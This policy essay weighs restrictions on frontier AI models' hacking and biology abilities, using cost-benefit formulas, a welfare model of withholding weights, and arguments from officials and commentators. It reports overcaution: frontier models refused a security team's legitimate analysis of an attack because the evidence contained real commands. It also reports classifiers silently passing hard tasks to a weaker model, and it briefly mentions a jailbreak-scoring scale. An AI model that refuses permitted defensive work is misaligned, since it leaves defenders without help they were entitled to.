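| 9 November | Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer security requests and 40% fewer biology requests |

The ability to find vulnerabilities went from restricted to public in just under five months. The change came within days of when Z.ai had planned to release the weights of GLM-5.3, a model that is strong at hacking. Anthropic attributes the change to better safeguards, and the timing alone does not show that competition played a part.

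A sensible rule would compare the restricted model with what attackers can get elsewhere. Suppose hacking skill could be measured on one scale, and the restricted model scores 90, the best open-weight model 60 and the fallback model 50. Because an attacker can download the open-weight model, the restriction keeps 30 points from them. An honest public user whose request is blocked gets the fallback model, which is less capable than the one the attacker has. The developer could raise the fallback to 60 and give attackers little beyond convenience.

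A member of the public who needs an exploit to test a repair may already get better help from GLM-5.3, which is free to download, than from Fable. Opus 4.8 was still answering the security requests that Fable blocks in November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic's documentation for Opus 4.8, quoted by CyberScoop, describes it as much less capable than Mythos Preview, which GLM-5.3 roughly matched at building complete attacks in Anthropic's own test. The comparison holds only for exploit-writing, since other evaluators found GLM-5.3 further behind on longer attacks. In biology, Anthropic did upgrade the fallback, from Opus 4.8 in June to Opus 5 by August.

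Anthropic's draft scale for judging jailbreaks gives a low "capability gain" score to a jailbreak if widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same thing. The scale also considers how many kinds of attack the jailbreak enables, how much skill it requires and how easily others could find it. If developers used the capability-gain criterion to decide which capabilities to restrict, they would release an ability to the public once open models had it.

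For now, the developer mostly decides whether a model's safeguards are adequate for public release. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos to the public. Eighteen days later it judged its own safeguards ready and released Fable 5. It had doubled the staff working on safeguards, and outsiders had tested them, but the release did not require outside approval.

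In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi objects that Anthropic gathers a lot of data on each model, then makes a judgement without saying which results would have changed it. He thinks most of these judgements are good. His main example of a bad one concerns a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of Anthropic's research. Anthropic released version 5.2 after judging that the threshold had not been met. Days earlier, the evaluator METR had estimated that AI was speeding up the company's research about 1.9 times, and potentially up to 3 times, though the estimate was for a different, internal model. A day after the release, Anthropic declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models.

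Governments do not yet offer a more open process. The test that defines a covered model under the June executive order is classified, and the US government joins Anthropic's reviews at the Specialized level. Applicants also have little protection. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. A published rule could name the open models used for comparison and set a date for each review, so that a restriction would end unless someone justified it again.

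### When another government can withdraw the minimum

A country that guarantees its people a foreign model depends on decisions others make about tiers. In June, Washington restored access to the public version last, so a population whose guaranteed minimum was Fable 5 would have waited longest.

Such a country's loss depends on which models it can still use. Suppose its people do $100 million of AI-assisted work a week. Merali's estimates imply that going back to a model one year older would lose them about $8 million a week, and losing every model about $45 million. A reserve based on an open-weight model eight months behind would cut the loss to roughly $5 million if there were enough chips to serve everyone. If the reserve could serve only half the users, the loss would be about $25 million a week.

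Capability tiers let a government withdraw access to only some of a model's abilities. A government that fears hacking can have the developer send security requests to an older model and leave everything else unchanged, which is close to how the June dispute ended. The guaranteed service would then continue after a change of policy abroad, with a few abilities missing.

A partial withdrawal is also harder to notice. When Fable 5 came back in July, users insisted that it had become worse. Paddo recounts that it took an outside testing company to show that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. A ministry might still receive the product named in its contract, but with reduced capability. It could detect this by running the same few hundred tasks every week and comparing the scores, and the contract could require the supplier to report any change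 in what the safeguards block.

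## Weighing the gains of control against its costs

A government that restricts a model prevents some harm but gives up some work, sales and trust. To compare the two, it needs a common unit and a way to add up effects that arrive at different times. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) makes this comparison for a developer deciding whether to publish the weights of a model useful to both attackers and defenders.

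### A welfare model of withholding

Commey divides users into three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, can steal the weights, distill a hosted model or use a foreign equivalent. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many organisations and volunteers who secure software. The developer can keep the model hosted and controlled, give it to selected defenders for a period before publishing it, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with almost none.

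Harm depends on the gap between what attackers can do and what defenders can do. The gap widens when attackers get the capability and narrows when defenders get it, especially if many defenders work on different programs. Welfare is the benefit from the model minus the harm, added up over all future years, with later years counting for less.

The condition for release is easiest to see in Commey's simpler case, where harm rises in proportion to the gap. The letters here combine some of Commey's variables:

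| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| K | Yearly harm from sophisticated attackers once they have the capability |
| λ | Rate at which those attackers find a substitute if the developer withholds the model; their average wait is 1/λ years |
| V | Extra harm that defenders prevent each year if the developer publishes |
| B | Other yearly benefits of publishing, such as privacy, competition and local control |
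| M | Extra yearly harm from opportunistic attackers if the developer publishes |
| I | One-off expected loss because nobody can recall published weights |
| ρ | Discount rate, which sets how much less later years count |

If the developer publishes, sophisticated attackers have the capability at once, and harm of K a year for ever is worth K/ρ today. If the developer withholds the model, the harm starts only when they find a substitute. Averaged over all possible waits, it is then worth K/ρ × λ/(λ + ρ). Withholding saves the difference between the two, which simplifies to K/(λ + ρ). The developer should therefore publish when the other effects of publishing are worth more than that saving:

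**(B + V − M)/ρ − I > K/(λ + ρ)**

Suppose K is $10 billion a year and ρ is 0.35, Commey's illustrative value. If attackers need six months on average to find a substitute (λ = 2), withholding saves about $4.3 billion. If they need just over a year (λ = 0.95, Commey's starting assumption), it saves about $7.7 billion. If they already have a substitute, withholding saves nothing by delaying them, and only opportunistic misuse and the one-off loss can justify it. When opportunistic misuse is bad enough to make the left side negative, withholding is better however quickly sophisticated attackers can find a substitute.

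Commey also ran a fuller version in which harm rises faster than the gap. With the starting values, the best policy was to give selected defenders the model 1.72 years before everyone else, which narrowly beat publishing at once with safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6%, giving defenders a head start in 31.3%, controlling access in 18.3% and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%.

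These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access won 7.7% of cases with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones. Comparing the inputs is more useful. Controlled access won 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and 38.2% when it was in the highest. Attackers' speed mattered less, as the share fell from 25.3% in the slowest quarter to 12.9% in the fastest.

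### Whether defenders finish in time

A head start helps only if defenders finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute and before the head start ends. If defenders complete repairs at a rate of μ a year and the head start lasts τ years, Commey's formula for the chance of this is:

**μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))**

If defenders have a six-month head start, attackers need six months on average and repairs take about five, the chance of repairing a flaw in time is about 50%. At the pace of Project Glasswing's confirmed open-source fixes, the backlog would take about two years to clear, so the average flaw would wait about a year and the chance would fall to 26%. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks AI-found flaws and passes them to defenders. It could speed up repairs, but Commey notes that the announcement gave no repair times.

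Safeguards can also slow defenders. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's security team tried to analyse the attack with frontier models through commercial APIs. The models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands, so the team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own computers. One incident cannot show how often this happens.

The model simplifies in ways that matter in practice. It treats access as all or nothing. In its basic form, attackers can use published weights immediately, although running Kimi K3 takes at least 64 AI chips. The model also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, so a single leak cannot help both at once. The main difference from the June 2026 order is that Commey models a decision about publishing weights, whereas Fable 5 was a hosted model that Anthropic could withdraw.

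### A simpler calculation for a hosted model

For a hosted model, the decision is how many months to restrict it. A rough formula is enough to show what matters:

**Net gain = p × h × min(D, L) − c × D − S**

- **p** is the share of misuse that the restriction stops.
- **h** is the monthly harm at stake.
- **D** is the length of the restriction in months.
- **L** is the lead time in months.
- **c** is the monthly cost to users, developers and defenders.
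- **S** is the lasting loss from customers who leave and do not return.

We use min(D, L), the smaller of D and L, because a restriction prevents no further harm once the lead time is over. The cost c continues as long as the restriction does.

Suppose p = 0.5, L = 6, h = $4 billion, c = $1 billion and S = $0.5 billion. These values are illustrative, not estimates. Each month for the first six months, the restriction prevents $2 billion of harm and costs $1 billion. After that, it prevents no further harm but still costs money.

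| Length of restriction | Net gain |
|---|---|
| Half a month | 0 |
| 3 months | $2.5 billion |
| 6 months | $5.5 billion |
| 9 months | $2.5 billion |
| 11.5 months | 0 |
| 12 months | −$0.5 billion |

A restriction takes two weeks to recover S, so one that a government soon abandons can cost more than one it keeps. On these numbers, an 18-day order would gain about $0.1 billion. In June, however, weaker models already had the disputed ability, according to Anthropic's own tests. If that is right, p was close to zero for that ability, and an 18-day order would have lost $1.1 billion.

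### Which inputs decide the sign

A restriction is worth keeping for at most L months, which gives a net gain of L × (p × h − c) − S. If p × h is less than c, a restriction of any length loses money, and longer ones lose more. The next table shows how far each input can change, with the others held fixed, before no restriction produces a net gain.

| Input | Value in the example | A restriction can pay only if it is |
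|---|---|---|
| p | 0.5 | above 0.27 |
| h | $4 billion a month | above $2.2 billion |
| c | $1 billion a month | below $1.9 billion |
| L | 6 months | above half a month |
| S | $0.5 billion | below $6 billion |

Changing the share stopped, the harm or the monthly cost by slightly less than a factor of two can reverse the answer. The lead time mainly affects the size of the gain. Estimates of the lead time in the policy debate range from just over four months, in a Mozilla report cited by Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, to David Sacks's upper figure of nine months. The best possible gain is $3.5 billion at four months and $8.5 billion at nine.

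**The share stopped** depends on who does the harm. Suppose a restriction stops 80% of the harm from criminals but only 10% of the harm from states, which can steal a model or rent access through intermediaries. If criminals account for 70% of the harm, p is 0.59. If states account for 70%, p is 0.31, and the gain after six months falls to about $0.9 billion. Gomes (2026) adds in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that some blocked users move to unsupervised services. He cites a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Those employees are not attackers, but they show how easily people get around a ban when substitutes are available.

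**The harm** is the hardest input to estimate because it is an average over rare events. A 10% monthly chance of a $40 billion attack gives h = 4, and so does a 1% chance of a $400 billion one. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. At the example's other values, restricting a model that would cause exactly $1 billion of damage a month would cost more than it saves, because it would prevent only half the damage. The calculation leaves out deaths and injuries, which a government would also have to value.

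**The monthly cost** includes lost sales, users' lost work and harm that defenders would have prevented. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg figure that put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $65 billion by August, or about $5.4 billion a month. A cost of $1 billion a month would be less than a fifth of that. Lost revenue overstates the cost to the country, though, because customers keep the money or spend it elsewhere.

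Willison (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who argues that developers recover much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. If a model would stay ahead for five months, each month of government delay uses up a fifth of that period, unless the government delays its competitors too.

Losing defenders may matter more than losing revenue. If the restriction also shuts out defenders who would have prevented $1 billion of harm a month, c doubles to $2 billion. That equals the harm the restriction prevents, so the restriction produces a net loss of at least S however long it lasts. Letting vetted defenders keep access, as Mythos partners usually do, can therefore determine whether a restriction produces a net gain.

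**The lasting loss** depends on how customers interpret the restriction. If an order permanently cost Anthropic 1% of its August revenue, the loss would be $650 million a year, more than the example allows. The OpenRouter data does not show customers leaving in this way after June, but it covers few of the institutions with the most reason to fear a cutoff.

### The case for control

People who favour control mainly believe that h is very large. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make the broadest version of the argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They want governments to keep advanced chips and model weights from terrorists and other rogue actors, much as governments guard nuclear material. Against rival states, the paper relies mostly on deterrence, including the threat to sabotage a dangerous AI project. Its focus on rogue actors fits Commey's result that the case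 for control grows fastest with opportunistic misuse.

American officials have argued more narrowly that domestic systems should be secure before others get the strongest hacking models. In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration had begun choosing which companies could use new models. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases.

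The argument for restriction is strongest when the harm would be permanent. A restriction that costs a billion dollars a month seems worthwhile if it prevents even a small chance of an engineered epidemic, and its benefits can exceed its costs even if the government doesn't stop every attacker. When a bank repairs a flaw during the lead time, the benefit also lasts after the lead time ends, which the simple formula leaves out.

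Graylin and Rosenwasser reply that a commercial model differs from enriched uranium because hundreds of millions of people have built their work around it. The nuclear comparison also fails once someone publishes an equivalent model. Officials can answer that this is a reason to lengthen the lead. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that Chinese models are about six and a half months behind, even though the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, and argues that they keep up only with American help. In the example, each extra month of lead adds $1 billion to the possible gain. The calculation would also have to include the costs of chip controls.

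### The case for wide access

David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's AI and crypto adviser until March 2026, changed his emphasis during the summer. The day after the June order, he presented the administration's side and said the next move was Anthropic's (Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet*, 2026). After the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, he warned that the country would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril" (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*).

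Sacks disputes both the harm and the cost. In September he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026)). In June he put the American lead at six to nine months and said every month counted (Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). When Kimi K3 came out, he noted that a Chinese model had topped a web-programming leaderboard for the first time (Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026)).

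A short lead reduces what a restriction can achieve. But restricting customers does not stop a developer from training its next model, so delaying sales by a month does not shorten the lead by a month. The restriction hurts the developer by reducing revenue and user feedback, which take longer to affect research. Kimi K3's leaderboard result is also weak evidence about h, since British and American testers found that it was well behind the best closed models at building attacks.

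Sacks's strongest argument, as Kahn reports it, is that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize", whereas he says Amodei thinks it is too powerful to distribute. In November Sacks predicted that a federal AI department would use its approval power to suppress opinions it disliked. The formula leaves out that risk, and blocking a model for its opinions would do harm without reducing misuse. Kahn replies that the United States regulates restaurants, cars and drivers without losing competition, and that it won the Cold War under strict rules on nuclear material.

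Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which makes a company pay when its product causes harm. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the European Union has already extended strict product liability to AI systems, under rules that start on 9 December. Under liability, developers don't have to wait for approval, and the threat of damages gives them a reason to invest in safeguards. But liability works poorly for the largest harms. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, so it could pay for a $1 billion incident, but no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic.

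Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Jamison (2026) argues in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* that blocking legitimate foreign buyers sends their demand to competitors. The competitors gain users, data and complementary software, and keep them after the restriction ends. On his account, S in the formula would grow with the length of the restriction instead of staying fixed. If it grew by $1 billion for each month of restriction, the example's gain would disappear.

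Jamison accepts controls on capabilities with clear military uses and on adversarial governments. These exceptions would cover much of what worries officials about Mythos, so the disagreement is partly about how to tell hostile users from ordinary ones. He also expected Beijing to close off its best models, which would give American companies an opening. China's October draft instead left API access outside the controls and promised almost immediate licences for open weights, which shrinks that opening and makes the competition he fears more likely.

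Graylin and Rosenwasser think denial has already failed. As evidence of lost trust, they point to Japan's Sakana AI, which advertised a new model as free from the risk of export controls, and to an open model from Rio de Janeiro's city government. Both models launched within weeks of the June order. Developers need longer than that to build a model, so the order probably influenced the advertising more than the decision to build. Their claim that chip controls sped up China's progress is hard to prove, because Chinese developers kept getting Nvidia chips throughout.

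Unlike Sacks, the two authors favour regulation at home. They note that more than 700 generative AI models had completed China's mandatory filing by the end of 2025, which undermines the claim that American rules would constrain only American companies. But China's filing system deals largely with content, so it is a weak precedent for testing whether a model can attack a power grid.

### Blocking powers under published rules

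Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, but objects to how it did so in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. He would limit the power to block models to risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

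Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes rules for developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Independent evaluators would examine the models and publish their conclusions. An agency could seek fines, stop further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

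The proposal also offers ways to limit the agency. The agency might have to ask a court for any remedy, except for temporary measures against imminent dangers, which would lapse if the court did not uphold them. It could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own view of the danger. On the public record, the June order would not have met that test, because it followed a report from Amazon researchers and no evaluator had published such a finding.

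Published rules could improve several inputs at once. Independent tests would direct restrictions at models with a high h, and customers who know when they could be cut off have less reason to leave, which lowers S. Muhaj and Kennedy (2026), in *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market*, argue that export controls have a "half-life" because rivals find substitutes, and that infrastructure buyers avoid suppliers whose access rules change without warning. They want Washington to control particular capabilities and treat predictability as an asset. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, similarly told Axios that it is hard to build when the target keeps moving.

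Critics suspect the developers want rules that protect their own position. Sacks calls Anthropic's approach regulatory capture, meaning that rules only a large company can afford to follow would shut out its competitors. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many safety concerns are sincere but the leading companies are also vulnerable to cheaper open models. Amodei answers that the proposals exempt small developers. This would protect start-ups but would not settle how the rules apply to a large open-weight developer, which cannot recall a model after release.

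The developers also disagree. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release, but a government could under Anthropic's. The institute adds that policymakers would still have to build most of what OpenAI's scheme needs, including the organisations that assess models.

Reviewing every model also costs money. Suppose each review delays a release by a month and costs $1 billion, and a dangerous model, once caught, stays restricted for the optimal six months. Leaving S aside, catching one would gain $6 billion, so the reviews would pay only if at least one model in seven were dangerous. A developer could avoid most of the delay by letting evaluators test the model while its staff are still developing it. Sacks's worry about long queues is therefore a good reason to review few models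 and start early, but it does not show that reviews can never pay.

US Senate negotiators from both parties have discussed letting the government block unsafe AI models, with companies able to challenge those decisions in federal court (CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). Their proposal would also stop states from enforcing some of their own AI laws. Anthropic opposes this unless the federal rules are at least as strong as the ones it has proposed. A separate bipartisan bill would let the Homeland Security Department order a model shut down in certain emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

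President Trump said in September that existing powers were enough, which suggested that he would not sign new rules (Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026)). The Democrats who take control of Congress in January plan more AI bills, but they would need his signature or enough votes to override a veto. Until a bill becomes law, the government can still restrict a model by letter, the method that makes the next cutoff hardest for customers to predict.
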